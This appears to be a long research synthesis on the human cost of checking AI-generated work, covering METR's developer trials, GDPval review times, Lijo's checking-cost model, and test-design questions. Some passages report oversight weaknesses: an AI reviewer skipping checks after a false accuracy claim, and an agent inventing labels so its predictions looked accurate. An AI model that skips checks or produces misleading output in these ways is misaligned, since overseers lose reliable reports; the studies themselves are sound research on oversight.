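None of these studies timed people as they checked code. The closest measurement comes from an older experiment at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). The 16 participants were developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI tools on each one.

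Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. People's own estimates of time spent with AI are evidently much less reliable than measured times, and the same may be true of reviewers' estimates of how long a review took.

Many of the developers also recorded their screens. The researchers labelled the developers' activity in ten-second steps and kept the recordings that were intact and consistent with the reported times. On tasks that allowed AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output, or roughly eleven minutes of the average two-hour task. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of them said they read every line of AI-written code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes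 to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and writing the code by hand.

The developer who asked for the code spent those eleven minutes checking it before any reviewer saw the pull request. The trial also recorded how long developers worked on a change after a colleague had reviewed it. Becker and colleagues report only a minor difference in this time between tasks with and without AI, and they judged the pull requests to be of similar quality. This suggests that the developers' own checking kept extra problems from reaching the reviewer. However, the trial did not measure how long reviewers spent reading the code.

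The 19% figure is for tools from February to June 2025 and shouldn't be applied to current ones. METR (2026) reported a second experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero.

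METR doesn't trust these estimates, and thinks AI probably saved more time than they show. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged others.

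METR also found that some developers worked on an unrelated task while an agent was running, and then had trouble saying how long the original task had taken. This problem would affect any attempt to time reviewers, because a person who supervises several agents looks at each one's work in short bursts, and the minutes spent on a single change are hard to separate. METR has considered shorter and more intensive experiments, and fixed tasks that participants can't choose.

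### Who pays for the review

An agent reduces the work of writing a change, but somebody still has to check it. That may be the developer who instructed the agent, as in METR's first trial, or a colleague, as at He and colleagues' company. In open-source projects, it is often a volunteer who has never met the person behind the agent. If that person submits code they haven't read, they save their own time by using the volunteer's.

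To collect programmers' views on reviewing AI-written code, Agarwal and colleagues gathered 38,709 public blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and used language models to label a sample of 3,100 by recurring theme. Some writers worry about low-quality AI contributions that shift the work of review onto maintainers. Others dislike spending more of the day reviewing and less of it programming, or fear that people will stop understanding their own software. Some argue that AI reviewers can take over or that agents can check their own work.

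Agarwal and colleagues used this material to build a theory with 26 factors and 67 relationships between them. Its central claim is that AI's effect on software quality depends on the expertise of a team's reviewers and how the team organises review. They present the theory as something to test, and they caution that some of the writing may come from companies promoting their products or from language models. The material shows what programmers argue about, but it can't be used to measure how many hours maintainers lose.

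Reviewers' questions give some idea of the evidence they want. In Zhong and colleagues' data, 31% of people's opening comments on human-written code were attempts to understand it, such as asking why the author had removed something, compared with 17% on agent-written code. Reviewers of agent-written code were much more likely to propose a change without asking a question or naming a fault (33% against 12%). Perhaps they don't expect a useful explanation from an agent, or perhaps agents' changes are simple enough not to need one.

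The developers METR studied often saw no sign that the AI knew the project's unwritten rules. One explained that a line had to stay because of an old special case the model could not have known about. A reviewer who finds one such mistake has reason to suspect others and may feel obliged to read all the code.

### What makes a change cheap to check

Programmers commonly recommend small changes, good tests and clear descriptions. Each has some support, though mostly from measures other than minutes.

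Agarwal and colleagues review earlier research that links the size of a change, its spread across files and the way the author presents it to the load on reviewers and the faults they find. AI tools seem to be making changes larger. At He and colleagues' company, the median AI-labelled change had 66 lines after the new goal took effect, compared with 41 for other changes. Size doesn't explain all of the extra review time, because AI-labelled changes still took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the final decision after the researchers adjusted for size. When a large change is split into small ones, the reviewer has to see how the pieces fit together, and each piece may wait separately for attention.

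Tests automate part of the check, so a reviewer who trusts them can concentrate on what they don't cover. In early work that METR described alongside its first trial, agents using an early-2025 model often got the main function of a change right but left out important tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules. Current agents may do better. But when an agent writes both the code and the tests, the reviewer also has to check whether the tests would catch a mistake, since both may rest on the same misunderstanding.

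A reviewer can learn from a good description what the change is meant to do and where to look. Duma and colleagues cite two studies from 2026. Pirouzkhah and colleagues found that pull requests drew more engagement from reviewers and were more likely to merge when the description specified what kind of feedback the author wanted. Gong and colleagues found that projects accepted agents' pull requests less often, and took longer to merge them, when the description didn't match the code. A false description may be worse than none, because the reviewer has to discover the mismatch before starting to check the change itself.

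These studies measured merge rates, elapsed time, comments or faults found. None gave reviewers the same change in a large and a small version, or with and without tests, and timed how long they took to reach a correct verdict. METR's labelled screen recordings show that such timing is possible, at least for people who work on one task at a time.

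## Expert review time in the GDPval benchmark

Unlike the code-review studies, OpenAI's GDPval benchmark recorded how long experts spent assessing AI work. The benchmark first drew attention for the claim, in OpenAI's September 2025 announcement *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, that leading models can do its tasks "roughly 100x faster and 100x cheaper than industry experts". The paper behind the announcement, *GDPval* by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, also counted the time an expert would spend checking the work and redoing it where necessary. With that time included, GPT-5 made experts between 1.12 and 1.39 times as fast.

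### How the tasks are built and graded

OpenAI chose the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product (GDP). Within them it picked the mainly computer-based occupations with the highest total wages, 44 in all, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and film editors.

Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from work they had done. Each task includes a request, usually with reference files, and the professional's own finished work, which might be a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other experts reviewed each task about five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, and the results here come from the 220 that OpenAI made public.

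To grade a model, another professional from the same occupation gets the request, the files and two unlabelled deliverables, one from the model and one from the human expert, and picks the better one or calls a tie. Each model produced three drafts per task, and three graders judged each draft. The grading was not perfectly blind. Grok, for example, sometimes referred to itself by name. In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

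### Adding the expert's time

The paper's appendix imagines an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. The calculation uses four quantities:

- H is the time an expert needs without AI, 404 minutes on average.
- R is the time an expert needs to review a draft, 109 minutes on average.
- M is the time the model needs to write a draft. GPT-5 is 90 times as fast as the expert, so M is about 4.5 minutes.
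- w is the model's win rate, the share of drafts that graders prefer to the expert's own work. For GPT-5 it is 39.0%.

If the expert asks for one draft, the expected time is M + R + (1 − w) × H. For GPT-5 that is 4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404), or 360 minutes. The speed-up is 404 / 360, or 1.12, which saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours.

An expert could instead keep asking for new drafts until one passes. That takes 1/w drafts on average, so the expected time is (M + R) / w, or 291 minutes, and the speed-up is 1.39. The expert would spend about 280 of those minutes reviewing.

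| Model | Win rate | Speed-up, model time only | Speed-up, one draft | Speed-up, repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o writes drafts the fastest, but using it slows the expert down, because the expert has to review each draft and then redo most of the tasks from scratch. Asking for a draft saves time only when w, the share of drafts that are good enough to use, is greater than (M + R) / H, where M is the time the model takes to write the draft, R is the time the expert takes to review it, and H is the time the expert would take to do the task alone. At GPT-5's speed, this threshold is about 28%.

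The costs follow the same pattern. GPT-5's drafts are 474 times cheaper than an expert's work, but the whole workflow is only 1.18 times cheaper with one draft and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated drafts.

### Why a perfect model would not be 100 times faster

If a model wrote every draft instantly and never failed, M would be zero and w would be 100%, but the expert would still spend 109 minutes reviewing each draft to find out that it was good. The speed-up would be 404/109, or about 3.7. Lijo calculates that the limit at GPT-5's actual drafting speed is 3.56, however good the drafts are.

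Only faster review can raise the limit on how much a model speeds up experts' work. If experts reviewed a draft in 55 minutes, a perfect model could make them about 7.4 times as fast. A 100-fold speedup would require them to finish the whole job, including review, in about four minutes.

The announcement's figure therefore describes something different from the paper's. OpenAI said in the next sentence that the figure covers only the model's running time and price and leaves out human oversight. In June 2026, the background text on a leaderboard still described models as about 100 times faster than experts on certain tasks, without this qualification.

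### What the 109 minutes measure

The review time comes from software that recorded how long graders took the first time they graded a question. A grader starts without knowing the task, compares the draft with another version and writes a detailed justification. An expert who had requested the draft would already know the task and could skip the comparison, so 109 minutes may overestimate the time needed to review a draft for use. But the other version makes omissions easier to notice, and a grader only has to decide which version is better. A lawyer about to sign a brief has to find any wrong citations in it, which may take longer.

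Patwardhan and colleagues think their repeated-draft estimate understates the model's speed-up, because the expert would improve the prompt after each failure and review later drafts faster. If every review after the first took half as long, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.39 to almost 2.

Other simplifications make the model look better than it is. The repeated-draft estimate uses the same 39% chance of success for every task. Suppose GPT-5 instead succeeded with 70% of its drafts on half the tasks and 8% on the other half. Its average would still be 39%, but an expert who kept requesting drafts until one succeeded would need about seven per task on average and would take almost twice as long as without AI. A sensible expert would give up early on tasks the model was unlikely to complete, so the actual time depends on how quickly people recognise those tasks.

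Models also win more often on short tasks, so the tasks left to redo are longer than average. The one-draft estimate uses the overall average of 404 minutes for these tasks. If they averaged 476 minutes, there would be no saving.

The calculation also excludes the time it takes to write the request. GDPval's requests are detailed, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut them to an average of 42% of their original length. Half an hour of extra writing would reduce the one-draft speed-up from 1.12 to 1.04.

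The 404-minute completion time is less certain than the 109-minute review time, because experts reported their own completion times and other experts only checked that these were plausible. The developers in METR's trial were badly wrong about how long their work took with AI. If GDPval's experts needed less than 291 minutes, drafts from GPT-5 would save them no time. However, the paper's summary statistics give a higher average of 9.49 hours (569 minutes) for the same 220 tasks. With that figure, the one-draft speed-up is 1.24 and the ceiling is 5.2.

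Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the time spent reviewing the expert's own work, although a supervisor would often check it. If every deliverable gets a 109-minute review, whether an expert or a model wrote it, the one-draft speed-up is 1.20 and the ceiling is 4.7.

### Drafts that lose but could be used

The workflow treats a draft as a failure when graders preferred the expert's version, however small the difference. Lijo points out that this assumption largely determines the result. The speed-up is 3.56 if failed drafts take no time to fix and 1.12 if they all have to be redone completely, and the published data only narrow it to between those two values.

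The paper's follow-up ratings of GPT-5 drafts that had lost help narrow the range. Further experts rated about 29% of a sample of these drafts as bad or catastrophic, 23% as better than the human version, and the remaining 48% or so as "acceptable but subpar". If an expert redid only the bad and catastrophic drafts, about 18% of all drafts would need redoing, and the speed-up would be about 2.2. The client would then sometimes get work that is usable but worse than the expert's own.

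It is unclear whether the 39% includes ties. Patwardhan and colleagues define the win rate as the share of drafts that graders rated better, which leaves out ties. But The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game* gives GPT-5's score as 38.8% on the measure that OpenAI uses for newer models, which includes ties, so the 39.0% probably includes them too. Including ties would suit the workflow, since an expert has no reason to redo a draft as good as their own.

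### Errors that reviewers miss

The formula adds a redo for every failed draft, so it assumes that the expert recognises every failure. If the expert missed 30% of failed drafts and sent them out, the one-draft speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.41, because each missed failure avoids a redo. But about 18 inferior drafts per hundred tasks would reach the client.

When two GDPval graders judged the same draft, they agreed about 71% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one called a tie. Later experts preferred 23% of the losing drafts, which suggests that the graders wrongly rejected some of them. If the later experts were right, the workflow would spend almost an hour per task, on average, redoing work that was already better than the replacement.

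Nobody planted known mistakes in the GDPval drafts, so the data can't show how many errors experts miss in a 109-minute review. Some of the missed errors would be serious. The experts rated about 3% of the losing drafts as catastrophic, or nearly 2% of all GPT-5 drafts, for reasons such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis leaves out the cost of such mistakes. Lijo addresses this by calculating how much a missed error must cost before a tool costs more than it saves.

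### Results for newer models

GDPval scores rose quickly after the paper. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.2*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* lists 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have repeated the review-time analysis for these models. The table applies the one-draft formula to their scores, using the old averages of 404 and 109 minutes and assuming that drafts are instant. The results are projections, because nobody has published how long experts take to review these models' work.

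| Model | Wins or ties | Projected speed-up | Share of expert's time spent reviewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.14 | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.68 | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.78 | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.14 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 2.27 | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.38 | 64% |

On these assumptions, the expert working with GPT-5 spends most of the time redoing failed drafts, so a better model helps a lot. With GPT-5.5, the expert spends almost two-thirds of the time on review. Halving the review time would raise the speed-up to 3.5, almost as high as a perfect model would reach with the old review time. The review time may also have changed since 2025. Better-organised drafts could be quicker to check, but if the remaining errors are subtler, as Zhu and colleagues' results with machine judges suggest, experts may need longer to find them.

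The newer models may also be slower. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 was more than 11 times as fast as experts, compared with 90 times for GPT-5. If the 404-minute average still applies, a draft could take up to 37 minutes. An expert who waited for it would then get a speedup of at most about 2.8 times, although most people would do something else in the meantime.

Other organisations use the GDPval tasks without measuring review time. For its *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*, Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, gives models a computer and web access to work on the 220 public tasks. It then rates the models with the Elo system from chess, based on blind comparisons of their work. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 ranked first with 1,890 points, ahead of GPT-5.5. The ratings show which model's work wins more often, but not whether a model saves experts time.

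### Experts timed while using AI

Benchmarks that report human review minutes are hard to find. The closest to GDPval is *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), which studies the economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. It uses the same 220 tasks as GDPval and has two expert versions of each, one made without AI and one with it. The recorded time for the AI-assisted version includes prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

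Experts with AI took about 23% less time on average, a speed-up of 1.3. That is between the paper's estimates of 1.12 and 1.39 for GPT-5 and far below 100. The agreement may be partly coincidence, because Zeinali and colleagues weighted occupations by their share of the economy and the experts did not necessarily use GPT-5. The study reports only each expert's total time, not how much of it was spent on review.

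The assisted work may also have been better. Z.ai's model GLM 5.2 matched or beat the AI-assisted versions about half as often as it did the unaided ones. But the judge was a language model, which agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons, and language models may favour text that another model helped to write.

The study's main measure of time saved excludes review. When a model's output matches or beats the unaided expert's, the time saved is the expert's time minus the model's running time. Otherwise, it is zero. On this measure, GLM 5.2 saves 1.64 hours (98 minutes) per task. But someone has to find out which outputs are good enough, and if that takes 109 minutes per task, as in GDPval, the review takes longer than the time saved.

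## Proposals for a standard measure of checking cost

GDPval's published figures include the time experts spend on review, but not the errors they miss. Lijo's preprint, *Counting the Bandages*, proposes a way to report both.

### Time saved and extra errors

Lijo compares two ways of doing the same tasks, one with an AI tool and one without. The clock runs until the worker hands the result to whoever will use it. An auditor who doesn't know how the worker produced the result then looks for errors, meaning anything the task's owner would send back. This gives two numbers:

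- Time saved is 1 minus the average time with the tool divided by the average time without it.
- Excess escaped errors are the share of results that contain an error when people use the tool, minus the share when they don't.

The second number can be negative, because a tool may catch mistakes that people would have made working alone. False rejections don't have to be counted separately, because a worker who throws away a good draft takes longer to finish.

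Whether to use a tool that saves time but lets through more errors depends on how serious the errors are. Lijo reports a break-even price, the minutes saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. He doesn't set a fixed price per error, because a wrong figure in a board memo matters more than a wrong colour on a slide. Suppose a tool saves 18 minutes a task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks. The break-even price is 18 / 0.03, or 600 minutes, so the tool saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than ten hours to deal with.

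Lijo applies this to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen to be too hard for GPT-4. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes, and 84.5% got the right answer. Those with GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got it right. The break-even time is about 47 minutes, roughly nine more than the task took by hand, so AI helped only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that.

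The break-even price can be very uncertain because it divides the time saved by the increase in the error rate, which is often close to zero. Suppose 5% of results contain an error without the tool and 8% with it. Even with 1,200 independent tasks done each way, the estimate of extra errors would range from about one to five per hundred tasks. If the tool saves 18 minutes per task, the break-even price could be anywhere from about 360 to 1,800 minutes. Few studies are that large; METR's first trial had 246 tasks.

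The result also depends on how the times are averaged. Suppose AI lengthens a ten-minute task to 15 minutes and shortens a 100-minute task to 90. The average of the two ratios shows a 20% slowdown, but the total time falls by about 5%. Lijo prefers the total, because a manager can see from it how many hours the tool saved. In METR's data, tasks took 19% longer with AI by the average METR used and 24% longer in total hours. The data can't show the share of tasks on which AI helped, because developers did each task only once, with or without AI. Lijo calculates that this share could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

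The preprint replaces the Time-Saved Benchmark that Lijo proposed in April 2026. One of the old benchmark's scores added the time spent redoing failed drafts to completion times that already included it. If 30% of drafts failed, the score understated the time saved by about 30 percentage points. The benchmark also counted the harm from errors that escaped checking as only the time needed to redo the task, and two of its headline numbers didn't match their sources.

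Researchers using Lijo's new ten-item checklist are expected to time both ways of working instead of relying on people's estimates, audit the finished work blind, and report money and time separately. They should also register their analysis in advance and allow for the fact that tasks done by the same person aren't independent. But they are expected to record checking time only if the study has the means to do so. A study could therefore report a good total time for a tool without showing how much of it went into checking, so the pair of numbers measures a whole way of working better than it measures checking cost.

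### How long a sensible person would check

Lijo also models how long a person should spend on a check. He treats checking as a search for an error that may not be there, and uses these quantities:

- q is the chance that the AI's draft contains an error.
- V is the number of minutes the person spends checking.
- κ (kappa, unrelated to Cohen's kappa) is the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. Easier checking means a smaller κ.
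- R is the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the person has found.
- c is the number of minutes an escaped error costs later, whoever has to spend them.

If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − exp(−V/κ). The formula comes from Koopman's wartime work for the US Navy on search, and it assumes that someone who hasn't yet found the error is equally likely to find it in any minute. If κ is 5 minutes, a person finds 63% of errors within five minutes, 86% within ten and 95% within fifteen.

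Each extra minute of checking costs a minute. In return, it gives the person a chance of q × exp(−V/κ) / κ of finding the error, and finding it saves c − R minutes. This benefit shrinks as the check goes on, so the person should stop when it falls to one minute. That happens when

V = κ × ln(q / q†), where q† = κ / (c − R).

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. Lijo's example sets κ at 5, R at 10 and c at 600 minutes, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The chance that an error remains after a check of the best length is q × exp(−V/κ), which equals q†. Someone who checks for the best length of time therefore lets errors through at the same rate whether the system errs in 5% of its drafts or 30%.

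The table applies the formula to Lijo's numbers, and then to checking that is twice as easy.

| Drafts with an error | Minutes of checking, κ = 5 | Escaped errors, κ = 5 | Minutes of checking, κ = 2.5 | Escaped errors, κ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 | 0.85% | 10.6 | 0.42% |
| 10% | 12.3 | 0.85% | 7.9 | 0.42% |
| 5% | 8.9 | 0.85% | 6.2 | 0.42% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 0.85% | 2.1 | 0.42% |
| 0.5% | 0 | 0.50% | 0.4 | 0.42% |

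A more accurate model shortens the work but doesn't reduce escaped errors until it is good enough to use unchecked. Easier checking halves the escaped errors in the first four rows and usually shortens the work too. In the 1% row, the check gets longer because looking for a rare error becomes worthwhile when it takes less effort.

### Where the model fails

The model holds κ fixed as accuracy improves, which assumes that errors don't become harder to find. But Zhu and colleagues found that language-model judges had more trouble spotting the wrong answers of more accurate models. Suppose a new AI system halves the error rate from 10% to 5%, but the average time to find an error rises from five minutes to ten. The optimal checking time falls from 12.3 minutes to 10.8, but the share of drafts with an undetected error doubles to 1.7%. Including the time later lost to those errors, people spend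 longer on the more accurate system's drafts.

The formula also depends on the shape of the detection curve. When Lijo tried curves in which the chance of finding an error changes as the check goes on, the best checking time no longer followed the formula, and the rate of escaped errors changed with the model's error rate. If people stop at the first error they find, slightly more errors escape when the model is more accurate. With Lijo's numbers, 0.60% of all drafts go out with an undetected error when the model errs in 30% of them, and 0.84% when it errs in 2%.

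A person who trusts the system too much checks too little. Someone who believes the error rate is a tenth of its true value spends about 12 minutes less on each draft, but ten times as many errors escape. After adding the time those errors take up later, they lose 33.5 minutes overall. Someone who overestimates the error rate tenfold loses only about seven minutes in extra checking. The prediction that too much trust makes people check less and miss more errors holds for any detection curve, but the exact amounts depend on the curve.

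The model also leaves out false rejections and drafts that contain several errors, and it assumes that repairs are always right. Lijo describes it as a source of predictions, and he hasn't tested any of them on people.

### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo tested two predictions on AI reviewers. A language model drafted briefs giving nine figures from three companies' accounts for the quarter ending in June 2026. The companies had published these accounts too recently for the models to have seen them in training. Each draft had either no error or one deliberately added error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter.

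The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of one company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours. Checking every line took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, which is worthwhile if more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but it almost always checked either every line or none. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 10% and above, it checked every line in every review. The formula predicts a gradual increase instead.

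In another test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer that only 3% did. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs still contained an error. None did when the reviewer was given the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the false figure saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes for the errors that remained. Telling the reviewer to treat the claimed record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing.

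Lijo stresses that the result is not direct evidence about people. The reviewer had received the prices and an error rate below the level at which a full check is worthwhile, so it mostly did the arithmetic it was given. Companies that use AI reviewers still face a risk, because an overstated claim about one AI system's accuracy could stop another from checking its work. The test also weakens one of the model's main conclusions. When the reviewer checked everything, its nine lookups caught every seeded error, so there was no fixed rate of escaped errors.

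Lijo ran the test on only one reviewer model and prepared the paper with help from Claude, which belongs to the same model family as the reviewer. He works on AI software for a living, but the paper doesn't evaluate that software.

### Testing people without their aid

Timing a person who has a checking tool doesn't show how much of the result comes from the person. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) proposes testing the same people on similar cases with and without the tool. Gan and Gan haven't run the test, and the percentages they report come from simulations.

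Their measure is d′ ("d-prime"), which represents sensitivity in the signal detection theory that Woods borrowed. It equals z(share of errors caught) − z(share of correct work rejected). The function z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

In the illustration, people reject 5% of correct work and catch 50.0% of errors without the tool and 91.1% with it. Their d′ is 1.645 without the tool and 2.993 with it. If the person and the tool supply independent evidence, the squares of their d′ values add, so the tool contributes 2.993² − 1.645², or about 6.25. If the tool tested alone has a d′ squared well above 6.25, either its evidence overlaps with the person's or the person isn't making full use of it.

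The approximate error rates in the experiment by Irons and colleagues give a d′ of about 2.0 for people who had the full article, 1.9 for those with three paragraphs and 1.8 for those with the model's explanation. The three groups could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones about equally well. But the people with the explanation missed more than twice as many errors as either other group, because they accepted answers much more readily. The highlights that Nguyen and colleagues tested lowered d′ from about 1.4 to 1.1, so they seem to have impaired judgement as well. These are rough calculations from group averages, but they show why a standard based only on d′ would hide many missed errors.

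Gan and Gan mainly worry that a good tool may weaken its users' skill. In their simulation, a better checking tool raises the share of errors caught from 86.8% to 99.3%. If the tool then fails after a long period of use, people catch 21.5% of errors, compared with 75.0% for people who had the weaker tool. The closest real evidence is a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors working without AI found growths in 28.4% of procedures before an AI aid was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study couldn't separate lost skill from other changes, such as a different mix of patients. If skill does fade, a checking cost measured today could soon be out of date, even for the same AI system.

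The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, already covers training, proficiency and oversight. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how to verify that competence for periods when an automated check is unavailable.

### Counting reviewed cases

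An organisation may care more about how many outputs its staff must check than how long each check takes. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), from the company Scale AI, measures the share of cases that people must review for a system to meet a reliability target. The researchers gave 16 AI systems 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence. The researchers then chose a confidence cut-off for each system, below which a person would review the answer.

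GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To qualify at a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. Sonnet's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. If this finding holds up, two systems with the same accuracy can need quite different numbers of reviewers.

Chatrath and colleagues assumed, without having anyone review the cases, that a person would get 90% of them right, however hard they were. The answers to which a system assigns the lowest confidence may well be the hardest for people too, and some may take hours to check. The share of cases reviewed is a useful addition to minutes spent checking and escaped errors, but it can't replace either.

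### Who checks, and for how long

A standard has to specify who the checkers are, because checking time depends on their expertise. Crowd workers are cheap and easy to recruit in large numbers, so researchers can repeat a test whenever a model changes. Experts are more like the people who approve a legal brief or a diagnosis, but they are expensive and differ widely in skill.

Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, watched 20 professionals use an AI agent to predict which employees would leave a company. The data didn't record who had left, so the agent tended to invent a label from the same variables it then used to predict that label. The predictions looked over 90% accurate, but this didn't show whether the model could predict who would leave. Of the 15 people who presented a trained model, 11 had this flaw. Experts questioned the agent's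 assumptions more often but finished less of the task in the 30 minutes allowed. A test that used only experts would leave out many of the people who now do such work with AI. A sensible compromise would be to report results for experts and ordinary users separately.

Language models could stand in for human checkers at very low cost. Zhu and colleagues' language-model judges agreed moderately with their human participants, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5 when both saw the model's reasoning. That may be enough to compare many systems quickly, but the judges' running time doesn't measure how long a person needs to check an output.

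Time limits make results easier to compare because every checker has the same amount of time to find an error. They also put long outputs at a disadvantage and leave out people's own decisions about how much to check. Without a limit, the test is more realistic, but the time checkers spend depends on their pay and patience as well as on the output.

According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a theoretical paper, each additional check lowers the guaranteed upper limit on the chance of accepting a false claim. It also lowers the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true one, because the checker may mistakenly reject it at any check. A review therefore has both a minimum and a maximum useful length.

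A test can also limit the number of checks instead of the time. In the evaluation of *U-Lens* (2026), a tool that helps people decide which parts of a long AI answer to check, each participant was limited to five checks. Checks averaged 2.65 minutes with the tool and 3.52 with a simpler tool. The evaluation also recorded how many of the five checks went to claims that turned out to be fine. This measures how well people choose what to check, but it wouldn't suit settings where people can keep checking until they are satisfied.

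### Mixing right and wrong outputs

Checkers shouldn't know which outputs are wrong or which system wrote them. Hiding the system's name is better for comparing outputs because it keeps the brand's reputation from affecting the result. But people normally know which system they are using, and their trust in it affects how many errors they miss, so a test that shows the names would be closer to everyday use.

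The share of wrong outputs in the test is harder to settle. Giving people 100 chances to miss an error takes 200 outputs if half are wrong, but 5,000 if 2% are wrong, as with a good system. However, a test full of errors keeps people alert. Lijo cites a 2005 visual search study by Wolfe and colleagues, which found that people often miss rare items.

Zhu and colleagues' verifiability score gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. This keeps lenient judges from scoring well, but it doesn't stop people from checking less when errors are rare. A standard could compare systems on an even mix of right and wrong answers, then run a smaller test at realistic error rates to measure how much the even mix overstates their scores.

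The test also needs a clear definition of an error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports studies in which people checking AI agents had subjective and changing criteria for correctness. If two checkers disagree about what the task requires, their disagreement will look like a missed error or a false rejection.

### Seeded errors or natural ones

Researchers who seed errors know exactly what is wrong and can put the same mistakes into every system's output, but those mistakes may be easier to find than the system's own. Natural errors make the test more realistic, but researchers first have to find them all, and any they miss will count as correct work. A good system may also make too few errors to test. In Lijo's experiment, the drafting model made none in 140 briefs, so he couldn't compare seeded errors with natural ones.

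The score can depend on which errors are seeded. Lijo's reviewer caught 89% of figures taken from the wrong company, which stood out because they appeared twice in the draft, but only 44% to 67% of other kinds of error. Researchers can make seeded errors less obvious. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) used errors that an AI might plausibly make, for example by misreading the task or generalising too far.

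Omissions are especially hard to catch. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI review tools. The best tool found 71 errors, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information. He didn't measure false alarms, and it is unclear whether human reviewers would miss the same errors. The results suggest that testing checkers only on wrong statements would make them look better than they are.

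Seeded errors are chosen in advance, so they may also miss mistakes specific to AI. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI-written research may contain errors unlike human ones, which reviewers could struggle to recognise. Training a model on human approval may also leave it with the errors that people are worst at spotting.

Ma and colleagues' task suggests a way to combine the two approaches. The researchers knew from trial runs that the agent tended to produce the flaw in the employee predictions without their planting it. A standard could use a collection of tasks on which systems reliably make known mistakes, but the collection would need updating as models improved and gradually stopped making them.

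### Baselines and reading speed

A standard measure needs to include how long the task takes by hand, because using an output that takes ten minutes to check saves a lot of time on a seven-hour report and none on a five-minute email. It also needs to include how well people judge the output without the aid under test. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, for instance, students judged answers about as well without the model's reasoning, so their high scores were little evidence of the reasoning's quality.

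The main argument against baselines is the effort they require. Doing a task by hand can take an expert a whole day, and METR found that some developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Unaided work also contains errors, so somebody has to audit it too. Using published estimates of unaided time would take less effort, but people often misjudge how long their own work takes.

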